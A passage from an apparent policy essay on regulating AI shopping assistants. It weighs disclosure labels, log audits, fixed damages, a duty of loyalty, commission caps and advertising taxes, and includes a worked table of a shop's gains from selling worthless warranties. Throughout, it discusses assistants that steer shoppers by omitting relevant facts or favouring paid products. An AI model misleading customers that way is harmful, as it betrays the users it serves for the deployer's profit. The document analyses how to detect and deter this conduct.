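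This works only if buyers know that the seller has the information, notice that it is missing and draw the right conclusion. Proof must also be inexpensive. Mandatory disclosure is most useful where one of these conditions fails.

Voluntary disclosure works badly for paid recommendations. A shopper who has never thought about commissions won't distrust an assistant for not mentioning them, so an assistant that takes no money gains little by saying so. It would also struggle to prove that it has no commission agreements. If the law requires paid assistants to identify themselves and regulators enforce it, shoppers can infer from a missing label that an assistant isn't paid. This may be the main benefit of "Sponsored" labels, since they barely reduced steering in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

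The argument also suggests disclosing facts that are more useful to shoppers. Knowing that the retailer earns $5 does little to help them choose a machine, but they can easily compare 78 decibels with 65. Requiring an assistant to state the noise level whenever a customer asks for a quiet machine would address the omission directly.

### Which rules change the deployer's calculation

The furniture shop that sold 300 worthless stain warranties for $100 each shows how different rules affect the gain from misleading customers. In the original example, the shop gained $7,000 by lying, after accounting for refunds, lost customers and a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine. Each hypothetical change below is applied to that example separately.

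| Rule | What it changes | Shop's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|
| No change | | $7,000 |
| A label puts off a quarter of the buyers | Number of customers misled | $4,000 |
| A ban on the technique raises the fine to $180,000 | Size of the penalty | $3,000 |
| Auditors read chat logs, which raises the chance of a fine to 15% | Chance of a penalty | −$3,000 |
| Buyers who find out can claim three times the price | Refunds | −$5,000 |
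| A duty of loyalty makes a shop that is caught hand over the rest of the warranty money | Penalty, in proportion to the profit | $5,800 |
| A limit on pay per sale | Commissions, which the shop doesn't receive | $7,000 |
| A tax on advertising | Cost of advertising | $7,000 |

The ranking depends on the numbers used, but the table shows why a large maximum fine can achieve little. A ban that nobody enforces adds nothing to the expected penalty, and tripling the chance of being caught raises it more here than increasing the fine by 80%.

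Manipulation by an AI seller is difficult to detect from outside. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that researchers can study what social media shows people by collecting public data, but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. The main laws on AI testing, including the AI Act and California's SB 53, mostly let companies choose their own tests and publish the results. Belli prefers the approach of food law, which defines what is safe and has authorities take their own samples.

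For sales assistants, that could mean giving regulators the right to see a random sample of logs, along with the deployer's instructions and any commission contracts. Logs contain private information, so auditors would need to remove names and limit how long they kept the logs. Undercover shopping would avoid much of the privacy problem, but it would miss an assistant that misleads only certain customers.

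Liability works well when customers discover the problem and have enough at stake to complain. Few people will sue over a $100 warranty, so fixed damages, such as the $1,000 in California's companion chatbot law, can matter more than a right to compensation. Liability does little to stop the sale of useless vitamins, because most buyers never find out that they don't work.

A duty of loyalty would require an assistant to put the user's interests before those of the deployer or a sponsor, as a lawyer must do for a client. It would cover the unresolved case of the assistant that asks only about suction, because a loyal adviser would also have asked about noise. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposes a weaker rule for EU law, under which a trader that exploits its digital advantages over a consumer would breach professional diligence. A full duty of loyalty seems too strict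 for a shop's own assistant, since people expect a shop to promote its goods. It suits a personal assistant that shops on someone's behalf much better.

When a brand pays an assistant's owner for each sale, limiting those payments would reduce the owner's incentive to let the assistant manipulate shoppers. The UK has banned product providers from paying commission to independent financial advisers for investment advice since the end of 2012. A similar rule could require brands to pay the owners of shopping assistants a flat fee. That would weaken the incentive without removing it, because a brand that sold nothing through the assistant wouldn't renew the contract.

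A tax on advertising mainly changes the amount of persuasion. In the earlier contest between two equal furniture shops, each sent 2,500 messages at 10 cents. A tax of 10 cents per message would halve this to 1,250, and each shop would still spend $250, half of it on tax. Honest and dishonest sellers would pay the same tax per message. Maryland's tax on digital advertising revenue, the first in America, does not depend on whether the advertisements are accurate, and no practical advertising tax would. Such a tax could also push companies to move from advertisements, which people recognise, to sales chats on their own sites.

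### The case against heavy rules

Most persuasion is lawful, and much of it is useful. A rule would do harm if it kept a pharmacist's chatbot from urging patients to finish their antibiotics, or a charity's chatbot from describing a famine vividly. Vague bans on manipulation are especially likely to have this effect, because companies avoid anything a regulator might later object to.

During the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, companies including Apple, Google and TikTok made the reasonable argument that the EU already has enough law, as Goutbeek (2025) notes in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarises a legal analysis which found that existing laws partly cover many of the targeted practices. The shopping assistant supports the companies' argument up to a point, since current law bans its worst tactics, but that is a reason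 to enforce the existing law.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year, or about €30 per person in the EU. This estimate includes the value of wasted time and covers all the targeted practices, not only those that involve AI.

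In the United States, the First Amendment limits how any legislature can regulate persuasion. The government may ban misleading commercial speech, but to restrict truthful advertising it has to show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require sellers to disclose plain facts, so a "Sponsored" label is much safer legally than a ban on personalised sales pitches. Political speech has stronger protection than commercial speech, even when it is false.

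In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't burden speech because it finds the speech too persuasive. Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacists' prescription records in marketing drugs to doctors, partly because the marketing was so effective, and the court struck the law down. Evidence that AI out-persuades human experts is therefore a poor legal basis for restricting it in the United States, much weaker than evidence that it misleads people.

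Small firms can complain that compliance would cost them more per conversation. Suppose testing an assistant and keeping the required records costs $20,000 a year. A marketplace with 100 million conversations would pay 0.02 cents for each, while a small shop with 10,000 conversations would pay $2, five times what a conversation was worth to the imaginary online shop (40 cents). According to Dolejš, the Digital Fairness Act would apply to traders of every size, with size affecting only the penalties. A sensible alternative is to make the companies that supply assistants to thousands of shops responsible for most of the testing, and each shop responsible for its own instructions and product data.

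### What a large demand estimate adds

A large estimate of demand makes the fixed costs of regulation easier to justify. Suppose an assistant misleads people in 2% of conversations and costs each of them $5, an average of 10 cents per conversation. A rule that halved this loss would save $50,000 a year over a million conversations, which wouldn't pay for one good auditor, but $35 million over 700 million conversations, which would pay for a large team.

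But when a rule's cost rises with each conversation, as with a filter that checks every reply, the size of the market doesn't affect whether the rule is worth having. The rule is worth having if it costs less than 5 cents per conversation, whether there are a million conversations or a billion. The decision then depends on how often assistants mislead people and how much it costs them, which can't be estimated from the number of salespeople or total advertising spending.

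Growth in demand also strengthens the case for fines based on turnover and for damages paid to each victim. Both rise as a seller reaches more people, even if the demand estimate is wrong by a factor of ten.
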